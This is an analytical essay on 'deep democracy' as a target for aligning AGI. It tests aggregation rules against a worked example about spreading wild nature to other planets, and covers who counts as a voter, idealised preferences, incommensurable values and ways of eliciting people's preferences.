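# Deep democracy after AGI: how to specify a system that reflects everyone's values, and the tradeoffs each choice makes

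## What deep democracy proposes and what it leaves open

Deep democracy is a proposal about which goals artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) should pursue. Making an AI system pursue the intended goals is called alignment, and somebody has to choose those goals. They could come from the developer, a government, the system's user, or a moral theory. Under deep democracy, the AGI instead follows a decision process that responds to everything that every person values and how strongly they value it. Tyler John gave the idea this name in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

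The phrase "deep democracy" has older, unrelated uses. Arnold and Amy Mindell use it for a way of facilitating groups, and the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai used it for the politics of housing activists in Mumbai.

John's proposal keeps the democratic ideal but drops elections. It is one answer to the larger question of whether today's institutions would still work in a far richer and stranger future. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) addresses that question for markets and democracy by examining whether the assumptions behind the standard arguments for each would still hold after transformative AI, space colonisation and radical economic change.

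### The case for it

John addresses people who want the long-term future to go well by their own standards and are therefore tempted to align AGI to their own values. He gives three reasons they might not. They may have no choice, because more powerful people will build the AGI without consulting them. They may object on principle, because imposing one's values on everybody is uncooperative, undemocratic and coercive. Or they may see that if many people did the same, everybody would race to build an AGI aligned to their own values, wasting a great deal of value. John offers deep democracy as a good second-best option for anyone moved by one of these reasons.

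Lack of power is an odd reason to favour deep democracy, because a person with no say over AGI also has no say over whether AGI is democratic. John addressed this problem in the comments under the post. He hopes that deep democracy would be better than the default outcome for a large majority of people, giving them an interest in banding together to push for it. The argument is then about a coalition's interests, and it is only as strong as one's guess about the default outcome.

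Deep democracy means aligning AGI to a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". A value function is a full account of how good or bad each possible outcome is from one person's point of view. "Entire" means that the process takes in all of that account, not only a ticked box, and "arbitrarily sensitive" presumably means that even a small change in what one person values can change the result. Present-day elections do neither, and John says he does not have them in mind. He points instead to the ideal behind quadratic voting (in which voters buy votes out of a budget, at a price that rises steeply with each extra vote on the same issue) and behind bargaining theory. He adds that, at that ideal, democracy is basically equivalent to "enlightened preference utilitarianism", the view that the best outcome is the one that satisfies people's well-informed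 preferences most in total.

He claims several advantages for deep democracy. No arbitrary dictator decides the future, and a 51 percent majority does not automatically get its way. Outcomes depend on how many people care about something and how much they care. Everyone's values keep some place in the long-term future, however odd they are. Every moral theory with adherents gets some consideration, which hedges against the chance that a wrong theory takes over. And if a few things are astronomically more valuable than everything else, there is a high chance of getting at least some of them.

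The definition implies almost directly that nobody is a dictator, but it does not imply the guarantee for unusual values, and a small example shows why.

### One hundred people and three options

A commenter asked John how his idea would keep 1 percent of people from being overridden if they cared about the suffering of wild animals, 49 percent wanted to spread nature, and the other half cared about neither. Suppose a society of 100 people can settle other planets and must decide whether to fill them with wild ecosystems. It can spread wild nature as it is (option S), spread it with measures against animal suffering (option M), or not spread it (option Z). The scores in the table run from 0 to 10 and are made up for illustration.

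| | People | S: spread wild nature | M: spread it with measures against suffering | Z: do not spread it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal advocate | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Nature supporters (each) | 49 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Nearly indifferent (each) | 50 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| First-choice votes | 100 | 49 | 0 | 51 |
| Sum of all scores | | 740 | 700 | 310 |

To get from a hundred value functions to one decision, the society needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. The most familiar is majority vote. If each person votes for their favourite, Z wins by 51 to 49, even though 50 of its 51 voters barely mind which option wins and the other 49 people rate Z at zero. The result doesn't reflect this difference because majority vote uses only ordinal preferences, which rank the options without measuring how much better one is than another.

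Cardinal preferences also measure how much a person prefers one option to another. The simplest rule that uses them adds up each column. S receives 0 points from the advocate, 490 from the nature supporters and 250 from the nearly indifferent, for a total of 740. M receives 9 + 441 + 250 = 700, and Z receives 10 + 0 + 300 = 310. So S wins and Z drops from first place to last, even though everyone's preferences are the same.

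However, adding scores treats one point on the advocate's scale as worth the same as one point on a nature supporter's. This is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. People's rankings don't support such a judgement, so a specifier who wants to add scores has to defend it on other grounds.

The unanimity condition, which economists call the Pareto condition, requires the collective ranking to place one option above another if everyone prefers it. Hardly anybody objects to this condition, but it can't rank any of the three options here because, for any two of them, at least one person prefers each. Choosing among them therefore still requires the comparison.

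Whether an option is a gain or a loss for someone depends on the baseline, which is the outcome that holds if people reach no agreement. If the baseline is Z, then M is a gain of 9 for a nature supporter and a loss of 1 for the animal advocate. If the baseline is S, the values in the table stay the same, but M is now a loss of 1 for the supporter and a gain of 9 for the advocate.

The example lets us test some of John's claims. Adding scores does overcome the lukewarm majority. The result also depends on how many people hold each view. With six advocates instead of one, and 45 nearly indifferent people instead of 50, M would beat S by 720 to 715. Even the single advocate's scores cut S's lead over M from 49 points to 40, so by any reasonable reading the sum is sensitive to her entire value function. Yet the winning option is the one she rates at zero. A rule can take full account of what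 somebody values and still leave it no place in the future, so John's definition doesn't guarantee what he promises people with unusual values. Keeping that promise requires either a particular kind of rule or a future that people can divide among themselves.

His answer to the commenter relied on both. He said that directly opposed values cancel, so society might put slightly less effort into spreading nature because of the 1 percent. This assumes that the outcome comes in degrees. But he thought that people's values are usually not direct opposites and that compromises can leave most people better off, such as spreading nature without sentience or with interventions for the animals' welfare. M is such a compromise. Almost nobody would hate it, but it wins under neither of the two rules discussed so far.

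### Hedging, and the power-law argument

The claim about moral hedging has a related weakness. John likens deep democracy to a real-life moral parliament, which philosophers imagine as a way to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable one finds it, and the delegates bargain. In an actual population, a theory's weight depends instead on how many people believe it and how much they care, which may be very different from how probable it is. If the animal advocate is right, the correct theory has one delegate out of a hundred, and a correct theory that no one has thought of has none. Still, the arrangement protects against the outcome John most wants to avoid, in which one wrong theory controls everything, and it does so without anyone needing to know in advance which theory that is.

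The power-law argument is more ambitious. Roughly, a quantity follows a power law when a few cases account for most of the total, as with personal wealth, and moral value may be similar. For example, the same 86 billion neurons could make up one human brain or the brains of 430 rats. People disagree about which would be better, but one is probably far better than the other, and advanced technology would create many more such choices. If moral value does follow a power law, a future without the few best things loses nearly all the value it could have had. John thinks that giving everyone's values a share of the resources makes it likely that some will go to the best things.

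If value grows in proportion to resources, a guaranteed small share is better than a small chance of full control only if the share is larger than the chance. Suppose a person values the future at 1 if their values govern all of it, and at 0 if someone else's do. If deep democracy would devote a share *s* of resources to their values, and they would have a chance *p* of winning everything in a contest, then the share is worth *s* and the gamble is worth *p*. The power law doesn't affect this comparison, because making the best things a million times more valuable would make both options a million times more valuable.

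Proportional division gives each view the same expected share of resources as a dictator picked at random from the population would. A view held by 1 percent of people is certain to get 1 percent of the resources under proportional division, and has a 1 percent chance of supplying a dictator who controls all of them. John claims only that proportional division has a high chance of capturing *some* of the most valuable things, which is right.

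To get a difference one has to add something. One candidate is trade. People who care about living ecosystems want habitable planets, while people who want as much of something as possible, and don't mind waiting, can make do with distant stars; each side can swap what it values less for what it values more. Let *g* be the factor by which such exchanges raise the worth of a person's share. Another candidate is the damage that a contest does. Let *d* be the fraction of the future's value that the fight destroys. The guaranteed share is then better when

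*g* × *s* > *p* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose a contender has a 1 percent share, trade makes that share worth five times as much, and fighting would destroy a fifth of everything. The left side is then 0.05, and the contender would need more than a 6.25 percent chance of winning for fighting to be the better choice. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument's strength comes from the gains from trade and the waste of conflict.

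How much people get from a small share also depends on what they value. Someone who wants a few thriving wild planets, and cares little about the thousandth, gets most of what they want. The animal advocate gets much less, because keeping a hundredth of the planets free of suffering does nothing for the animals on the rest. She would have to trade her share away for better treatment of animals elsewhere.

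Blending everyone's wishes is a worse compromise for people whose values follow a steep power law. In the table, the advocate gives M a score of 9 out of 10, which assumes that getting close to what one wants is nearly as good as getting exactly that. People with steep power-law values would reject this assumption. To them, almost every blend is worth close to nothing, and compromise helps only if it sets aside part of the future for exactly what they want. One commenter pressed John on a similar point, asking why anyone should accept a future that is merely all right when they could aim hard at their favoured view and have a small chance of getting nearly everything.

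John conceded part of the point in his reply. He wrote that people whose values are fragile, and who keep wanting more the larger the universe gets, would do much better under deep democracy than under ordinary democracy, and arguably better than after a coup by an arbitrary dictator. The comparison with ordinary democracy is convincing, since a 1 percent minority can lose every vote. He allowed that gambling on dictatorship could be worth it for somebody who already has a lot of power, though such a person also risks a wasteful race and being cut out by everyone else as punishment. These powerful people, for whom *p* is well above *s* in the terms above, are also the best placed to stop deep democracy from happening. Their consent depends on how large *g* and *d* are, which nobody has measured.

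### Whose decision, and which process?

Fin Moorhouse, a research fellow at Forethought who comments on the forum as finm, began a long reply by asking whom the proposal was for. If it is for individuals, he argued, each person does best, given what everyone else does, by having their own AI pursue what they care about, so a world in which everyone points their AI at the common interest is not stable. He then considered AI companies, which mostly try to serve demand, and saw no obvious moment when executives would sit down to choose a set of values for the AI. He expected that by default they would keep training base models and splitting them into many specialised versions, which mostly carry out specific instructions from particular people. If a model broke off from its work to pursue a moral vision, customers would stop using it.

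The remaining, extreme case is an executive who holds total power through a single AI system. Moorhouse doubted that sharing control is clearly better in this case. A ruler with a reasonable moral outlook would be uncertain about morality, keen to deliberate and concerned for other people, so acting directly on that outlook need not turn out worse in expectation than sharing control. Democracy obviously looks better if the ruler's outlook is plainly bad. He agreed that such rule would be illegitimate and uncooperative, but suspected that an all-powerful AI with a democratic target would also do badly by those standards, compared with actually giving up the power.

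On the most sympathetic reading Moorhouse could find, deep democracy is a system of government that prevents destructive competition between people with armies of AIs and combines their values as well as possible. He was not persuaded that competition would be so destructive, since war is unattractive even to expansionary states, and he suggested that trade already does much to combine people's values. John replied that he was asking which values should guide the future and was fairly agnostic about the mechanism. Moorhouse said this made the argument much clearer to him and that he was more sympathetic to it.

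It partly answers the question of whom the proposal is for, because anyone with influence over the direction of AI can ask what to aim at. But agnosticism about the mechanism makes the other half of his criticism harder to answer. He wrote that the phrase "deeply capturing and being responsive to every single person's values" is close to being good by definition. He expected that anyone forced to specify the system would find that every particular version makes tradeoffs, "cf Arrow, though that's a bit overblown". He was referring to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about which attractive conditions a rule for combining rankings can satisfy together.

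John describes the ideal in conflicting ways. The post equates it with preference utilitarianism, which adds up people's satisfaction. In the comments, he said he liked Nash bargaining, which multiplies people's gains. Moorhouse pointed out that the two almost never choose the same outcome. John granted that the post was very unspecific because it was so short, and said that finding a rule that captures strength of preference far better than present elections do was core to his work. Moorhouse similarly concluded that much of the work lies in determining which democratic mechanisms are best, and less in showing that the future's values should be chosen democratically.

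Another commenter found the idea a bit circular, because a person who wants to build a deeply democratic AGI must value deep democracy, and so is still aligning AGI to their own values, which happen to include everybody else's. The commenter also thought an AGI that shared their own values would be nice to everyone, and probably nicer than one that followed an average of what people want now, before further reflection. John accepted that his target is not neutral, since it presupposes values that some people will dislike and gives each person a worse outcome than they would choose for themselves. He again defended it as a bargain that people with very different values each have reason to accept.

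I think that defence is right and shows that the circularity is fairly harmless. Anyone who picks a target acts on some value. Deep democracy differs from dictatorship in whether people who don't share the chooser's values could agree to the target, and that depends on the details. Moorhouse noted that there is no especially neutral way to decide how much extra weight a person should get for believing an issue has higher stakes, which is especially awkward for the power-law argument. John agreed that no method is fully neutral but maintained that some are much more neutral than others and command much broader consent, a claim that we can only judge one method at a time.

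A specifier therefore has to make at least these choices, and in the nature example any of them could change the winner:

- Who counts. The table has no row for the wild animals, whose suffering is the point in dispute.
- Which of their values count. The fifty nearly indifferent people might feel differently after a month of study, and the process could go by what they want now or by what they would want then.
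- How to learn those values. The scores have to come from somewhere, whether from surveys, from behaviour or from an AI system that speaks on a person's behalf.
- How to combine them. Majority vote and addition have already disagreed, and any rule that uses strength of preference has to say what makes one person's scores comparable with another's, or how it manages without the comparison.
- Which baseline to measure gains from, and whether people can improve their position by threatening to make it worse.
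- How to keep reports honest, given that people who barely mind can claim to mind a great deal.
- What to decide collectively at all. With enough planets, the nature supporters and the animal advocate may not need a single answer.

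## Deciding who counts and which of their values count

The nature example started with a fixed group of a hundred people. They could not have chosen themselves by a vote, because somebody would first have had to decide who could vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and a better voting method doesn't solve it. Arrhenius points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that a group can use a democratic method and still fail to make a democratic decision if it is the wrong group.

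Small changes to the group can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three of the fifty nearly indifferent people are 17 and the voting age is 18. Without their votes, Z falls from 51 to 48 and S wins with 49.

### Everyone whom the decision affects

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who has to obey it. According to *Who should decide* (2024), these two are ahead of a third answer, which gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. The paper also says that both principles imply democracy should become global to some degree.

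The all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, is circular as it stands, because whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who is in the group. One solution is to include everyone whom any available decision could affect. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, reads the principle expansively, so that even foreigners far outside a state's territory get a say in decisions that affect their interests. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading but objects that the principle can then no longer draw boundaries between groups, which was its original purpose.

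That objection is serious for a national parliament but matters much less for an AGI that shapes the whole world's future, because deep democracy is meant to respond to every person anyway. Citizenship and residence, which take up much of the academic debate, hardly matter here. But the expansive reading gives no reason to exclude people who aren't alive now, or beings that aren't people.

It also gives no reason to stop at equal votes. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that if people get a say because of their interests, it is not obvious that everyone should get an equal say. In the nature example, each nearly indifferent person has one point at stake and everyone else has ten, so weighting votes by stakes would turn Z's narrow win into a defeat by 490 to 60.

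In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller finds neither of the leading principles satisfactory. He argues that three things have to be settled together: who decides, where and to whom the decisions apply, and which issues are on the agenda. This is useful advice for anyone specifying a system, because leaving a group out does more harm when the process is allowed to decide more about that group.

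### Children, future people and animals

Children are usually excluded from voting on the grounds that they lack the knowledge and judgement to vote well. This argument is weaker under deep democracy, because an AI system might learn what a child values without asking the child to compare manifestos. But a six-year-old's values will change, so the designers of a process that settles the next million years have to decide between counting what she wants now and what she will want at thirty.

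Future people can't take part. In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Arrhenius mentions the possibility of proxies who represent them, but the decision itself determines which future people will exist. Giving a proxy vote to everybody who might exist creates an electorate made up mostly of people who never will, and it is unclear what such a person loses by never existing. Counting only those who will exist whatever is decided excludes too many people. Settling other planets, for example, changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so after a few generations hardly anyone would qualify. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Torbjörn Tännsjö uses this problem to find where the view of democracy as a way of adding up interests has to give way to one of democracy as a way of finding the right answer.

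If animals count, they could vastly outnumber humans. A commenter on John's post called a humans-only rule arbitrary and speciesist, and noted that a vertebrates-only rule leaves out octopuses. But a rule that admits every being with good or bad experiences also admits insects and perhaps nematodes, and human interests then carry almost no weight. In the table, each added animal has the animal advocate's scores (0 for S, 9 for M, 10 for Z).

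| Electorate | First-choice votes, S to Z | Sum of scores, S / M / Z | Majority winner | Winner by addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 people | 49 to 51 | 740 / 700 / 310 | Z | S |
| Three nearly indifferent people left out | 49 to 48 | 725 / 685 / 292 | S | S |
| Five animals added | 49 to 56 | 740 / 745 / 360 | Z | M |
| 391 animals added | 49 to 442 | 740 / 4,219 / 4,220 | Z | Z |

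Adding five animals is enough to make M the winner by addition, but it doesn't change the result of the majority vote. With 391 animals, Z wins by addition by a single point, and the 49 nature supporters get the outcome they rate at zero. Removing three people changes the result of the majority vote but not the winner by addition. So whether a dispute over membership changes the outcome depends on the aggregation rule.

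The animals' scores are guesses, too. A proxy who thinks most wild animals have lives worth living would put Z at the bottom, and then no number of animals would make Z win.

### Voters who can copy themselves

Digital minds, meaning software with experiences or preferences of its own, would be far easier to multiply than animals. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) how this undermines one person, one vote. The rule works among humans because children take many years to become voters and parents can't dictate their opinions. A digital mind could copy itself as fast as it could pay for computers, and every copy would start with the same opinions, so buying computers would amount to buying votes.

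The advocate in the nature example could exploit this under addition too. If she were software, five copies of her would have the same effect as the five animals, and 391 copies would get her the outcome she likes best.

One way to stop people from buying elections by making copies is to have copies share their original's vote. This becomes less fair with time, because two copies who have led separate lives for fifty years may be as different as any two people, yet each still has half a vote. Alternatives are a waiting period before new minds can vote or a limit on how many minds anyone may create, though somebody would have to enforce that limit everywhere.

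Someone who makes digital minds might also choose what these new voters want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, raises the possibility of digital minds designed never to complain about servitude, and even to enjoy it, although the servitude might still be bad. Giving these minds votes would add to their maker's power, but if they were excluded, their only protection would be other people's concern for them.

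### Starting with living adults

John's post referred to "every person", and when the commenter asked who that included, he conceded that any answer is a value judgement, even giving priority to conscious beings or to beings with preferences. He saw no option but to argue politically over who gets a vote, and then to use deep democracy to give status to others. If only adult humans vote, for example, those who care a lot about animals can use their votes to give animals a correspondingly high status.

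A commenter on *Moral Alignment*, a forum post that argues for aligning AI with the good of all sentient beings, made a pragmatic case for starting with living humans. The commenter argued that having a say over AI has nothing to do with moral status, and that people give each other a say because they need each other's cooperation to build it. On this view, nobody needs the cooperation of animals, but they will get their share of the future if someone who does have a say cares about them. Another commenter replied that if membership follows from the need to cooperate, heads of state and employees of AI companies should get far more weight than everyone else. The first commenter answered that one equal share for each living human is the simplest rule people could converge on without fighting, and that avoiding the fight matters much more than the exact shares.

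That answer is a decent reason to start by giving every human an equal share, but it is a prediction about what people will agree to. The sceptic in the exchange thought a deal among a few powerful people was drastically more likely. The need to cooperate can't by itself justify including anyone too weak to cause trouble, and a great many humans are that weak.

John's plan for extending standing can fail in at least three ways. The first is that too few voters care. He assumed a process that does justice to the strength of people's preferences. Addition does count strength, but the animals in the nature example still lose, because the 49 supporters' small losses from M add up to more than the advocate's gain. Under addition, a minority wins only if its size multiplied by its strength of feeling exceeds the same product for its opponents.

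Letting the initial voters decide who else counts can also fail because they benefit from excluding others. *Convergence and Compromise* observes that past progress against discrimination depended on groups speaking up for themselves through protests, strikes and movements. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. The voters may also include others too late. If their first decision permanently fills planets with suffering animals, a later vote to give animals a say won't help them. A system that starts with only adult humans voting should therefore postpone irreversible decisions about everyone else until the voters have reconsidered who counts.

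### What people want now and what they would want

Even when the electorate is fixed, whoever specifies the system has to choose which of each person's values to count. The simplest choice is to count what each person wants now. This requires no guesses about what people would want if they were better informed, and nobody can complain that an AI overruled them for their own good.

People want many things they don't value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) points out that a list of preferences mixes values with impulses, addictions and fads. Such a list might show that someone puts career before relationships, but not whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Preferences can also rest on misinformation or adapt to oppression, so *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) treats them as evidence about what AI should do, not as the final standard.

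Informed preferences are the ones people would have without their factual mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision but doesn't help him, and most people would say without hesitation that he really wants box B.

Fully idealised preferences go much further, and Yudkowsky's own proposal is the best-known version. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have a superintelligent AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on the parts where people's wishes agree. He defines it in a sentence of several clauses, each of which adds a step:

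- *If we knew more.* The AI corrects false beliefs, such as Fred's about the box.
- *Thought faster.* It works out what people would prefer after more thought, including better ways of getting what they already want.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. If the real reason is hatred, which Fred himself condemns and hopes to outgrow, the AI disregards the wish.
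- *Had grown up farther together.* It models people influencing one another, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
- *Where the extrapolation converges.* If people's future wishes depend on choices they haven't made yet, it leaves those options open.
- *Where our wishes cohere.* It weighs numbers and strength together, so a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of people might counter a weak, confused one of 60 percent.
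- *Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish.* People's own wishes determine which of their desires go into the calculation, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky also proposed three measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how much those wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. All three weaken the case for acting on a wish, and they do so much more when the wish is "do this" than when it is "don't do that". If humanity's wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and fail visibly.

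This caution is sensible, but it favors inaction. Filling planets with ecosystems requires the AI to act, while leaving them empty doesn't. So without strong agreement, the nature example ends in Z, the option with the lowest total score.

Yudkowsky's later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says that animal-rights activists shouldn't need to seize control of the process to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objects should be decisive. The nature supporters are a counterexample. None of them wants animals to suffer, but each slightly prefers nature without interventions, and together they outweigh the advocate. The article also says that CEV is far too difficult a goal for a first attempt at advanced AI.

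### Two ways to reflect, two different people

Idealisation requires decisions that *Convergence and Compromise* calls free parameters. A person must decide whether to care about consistency and, if so, how to resolve contradictions among their preferences. They must also decide how much weight to give first intuitions against a simple theory, which arguments should count as persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their starting point. The essay argues that if there are no moral facts independent of what people think, none of these decisions has a correct answer. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

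Moorhouse and MacAskill use this to argue that different people won't converge on the same view. Deep democracy doesn't need convergence, because it is meant to combine differing views, but it does need each person to have a definite view. The same free parameters make that doubtful. The same person could arrive at different values by reflecting in a different way, or just by meeting the same arguments in a different order.

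Suppose everyone has the facts right. If people reflect in a way that puts most weight on arguments about suffering, five of the fifty nearly indifferent people come to share the animal advocate's scores, making six advocates, enough for M to win by addition. If people instead put most weight on their sense of awe at wild places, the same five come to share the nature supporters' scores. S then wins by addition with 765 points, and it wins the majority vote by 54 to 46.

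CEV would choose the procedure according to people's own wishes about how to reflect. But few people have a settled wish about how to weigh intuitions against simplicity. Where the result depends on such choices, Yudkowsky could treat the variation as spread and have the AI hold back. The AI would then hold back on many of the questions people disagree about most.

If instead there are moral facts that any careful thinker would find, reflection should bring people's views closer together. *Convergence and Compromise* says this makes agreement more likely, but that people may not want to act on what they discover, because many would probably find their idealised self alien and undesirable. People also aren't persuaded by an argument just because it is better, and the paper compares persuading them to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

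Yudkowsky set a stricter limit on extrapolation for humans than for AI. He wrote that a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. This limit would suit deep democracy too. The process could correct mistakes that people would admit once someone explained them, and use more distant extrapolation only to warn against irreversible choices. It would lose some of the wisdom that idealisation promises, but people could still recognise the values as their own.

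### Values that don't fit on one scale

All of this assumes that a person's values fit on a single scale. But the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning there is no common measure for ranking them. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) uses this to object to building an AI around any fixed set of values. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights to discover and no utility function can completely represent a person's values, so John's "entire value function" would not exist.

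The problem is easy to miss because a torn person can give the same scores as an indifferent one. Somebody who scores S and M at 5 each may not care which wins, or may care a great deal about both wildness and suffering and be unable to rank them. Philosophers distinguish the two cases by improving one option slightly. An indifferent person will then prefer the improved option, but a torn person will still be torn.

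Adding scores treats both people alike. If the fifty nearly indifferent people are actually torn, and any score from 3 to 7 would represent their views on S and M equally well, then S totals anywhere from 640 to 840 and M anywhere from 600 to 800. These ranges overlap, so the totals no longer determine a winner.

A system can keep a list of every option that no other option beats on all values. Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, since the system eventually has to act on one of them. It will then have to weight the values, choose arbitrarily, or keep asking humans, which doesn't scale. He is right, but human governments also have to make such choices all the time. His objection is to specifications that stop changing, so the natural remedy for a deep democracy is to revise its specification regularly, though this doesn't help when a decision can't be reversed.

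Edelman and colleagues suggest "thick models of value", which would record why people want things and how their values relate, so that a system could tell a lasting value from a passing want. For example, a thin model would record only that someone prefers honesty, while a thick one would add that they value it because it makes trust possible. Knowing the reason helps a system apply the value in situations nobody has asked them about. In another of their examples, an AI assistant finds that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

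In the nature example, every nature supporter gives M a 9, but their reasons may differ. Some may want planets full of life, while others want places that nobody manages. Intervening against animal suffering would take nothing away from what the first group wants, but it would defeat the second group's purpose. Knowing these reasons could help people design a better version of M, which they couldn't do from the scores alone. But if a conflict remains after everyone understands each other's reasons, someone still has to choose.

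Thick models also need a standard for what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues criticise attempts to correct preferences for bias or missing information, because terms such as "full information" depend on judgements that the preferences can't supply. Their own approach also depends on outside judgements, though it is more open about them. They compare its constraints to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say, but whoever sets the constraints still has considerable power. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is mostly theoretical so far.

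### Preferences about how other people live

People also have preferences about other people's lives, and some of these are hostile. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad mention sociopaths and sadists as one reason to doubt that human preferences are the right target.

Counting every preference avoids having an official decide which desires are acceptable, but it leads to cruelty if enough people enjoy it. For example, if ten people would each gain 1 point from watching somebody's humiliation and the victim would lose 9, the humiliation would raise the total by 1 point.

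Discounting such preferences by anything less than 100 percent only raises the number of spectators needed to outweigh the victim. At half weight, the ten spectators contribute 5 points and the victim is safe, but nineteen spectators would contribute 9.5, which is enough.

The remaining option is to exclude these preferences, which Robert Goodin called laundering in his 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences". The economist John Harsanyi, a preference utilitarian, excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarians help other people out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person is no reason to help them hurt another. Excluding such preferences protects the victim however many people hold them, and it would also stop people from gaining bargaining power through hostile wishes.

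But somebody has to identify the motive, and a person who wants to punish unbelievers may sincerely think it is for their own good. Under CEV, the test would be the same as for Fred: whether the person would disown the hatred on reflection. That test fails with a sadist who has thought about his sadism and is content with it.

A simpler rule would count only what people want for their own lives and exclude all preferences about others. This avoids judging motives, but it excludes compassionate preferences along with malicious ones. In the nature example, nobody plans to live on the planets, so every score in the table would be excluded. The rule would also block John's route for extending standing, because under that route animals and future people depend entirely on what current voters want for others.

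## Learning what people value and letting AI speak for them

The nature example came with a table of scores, but in practice somebody has to find these out for billions of people and for options nobody has described yet. The simplest method is to show people two options at a time and ask which they prefer. Most people find this easier than explaining their values in general, and AI companies collect much of their human feedback this way. But deep democracy also depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another, and their answers contain very little information about that.

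### What a choice between two options leaves out

In the nature example, 49 people prefer S to Z and 51 prefer Z to S, and S has 430 more points in total. Suppose everyone still prefers the same option, but most people's preferences change in strength. Each nature supporter now gives S a 6 and Z a 5, each of the fifty people who were nearly indifferent gives S a 0 and Z a 10, and the animal advocate keeps her scores. A poll would still show 49 percent for S, although Z now has 461 more points.

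This assumes that people always pick the option they value more. Real people are less consistent, which helps a little, because someone with a slight preference for Z will sometimes pick S. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the share of answers that favour *y* over *y′* as

*P*(*y* ≻ *y′*) = E[*F*(*r*ᵢ(*y*) − *r*ᵢ(*y′*))].

Here *r*ᵢ(*y*) is the value that person *i* places on *y*, and E is the average over everybody. The function *F* turns the gap between the values a person places on the two options into the probability that they pick *y*. Total welfare depends on the average gap, but the poll measures the average of *F* applied to the gap, which doesn't determine the average gap unless *F* is a straight line.

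The usual *F* is the logistic curve, which is almost flat at both ends. A preference of 4 points and one of 8 points both make the choice nearly certain, so they look the same. Suppose 32 percent of people prefer S by 4 points and 68 percent prefer Z by 1 point. The first group picks S 98 percent of the time and the second picks it 27 percent of the time, so S gets about half of all answers. A population with no preference would give the same result, even though S is worth 0.6 points more than Z to the average person in this one.

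Halpern and colleagues also report a bound, due to Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, on how much welfare this can lose. Everyone's values are put on a scale from 0 to 1, and η measures how closely people's answers follow their preferences. At η = 0 they answer at random, and at a very high η even a tiny preference determines the answer. If each person makes one comparison and η is large, then for any rule there is some population in which the best option yields at least about η/2 times as much welfare as the rule does. As η rises, people's answers reveal less about how strong their preferences are. The bound describes the worst case, and typical losses may be far smaller.

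Asking the same person a second question helps much more than one might expect. If everyone is asked about the same pair of options twice, people with no preference contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong views almost never do. The repeated answers can therefore distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between passionate camps, which single answers can't do.

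According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people of each type there are, which lets a designer optimise for any measure of welfare, including ones that favour the worst off. The proofs assume that an option's value is a weighted sum of known features, such as how wild a planet is and how much its animals suffer, and that the problem's structure meets some mild conditions. One version assumes that people answer with logistic noise, and another that they always choose what they value more. In a different model, asking people for the best of three options reveals nearly everything about their values, again under structural conditions. How long someone takes to answer can also indicate how strong their preference is.

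These methods still require an interpersonal comparison. The logistic models measure value by how consistently a person answers, so a nature supporter who clicks carelessly will look as if she hardly minds, and a nearly indifferent person who answers very carefully will look passionate. Treating equal consistency as equal strength of feeling is a judgement that more questions of this kind can't test. The list of features may also be incomplete, for instance if it leaves out whether anyone manages the planets.

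### From mediators to representatives

Even two questions per person for each decision are too many if a society faces thousands of decisions. Language models can help by applying what people say in their own words to options those people were never asked about.

The best-known starting point is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the machine revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants had a small but consistent preference for the machine's statements over those of human mediators, choosing them about 56 percent of the time.

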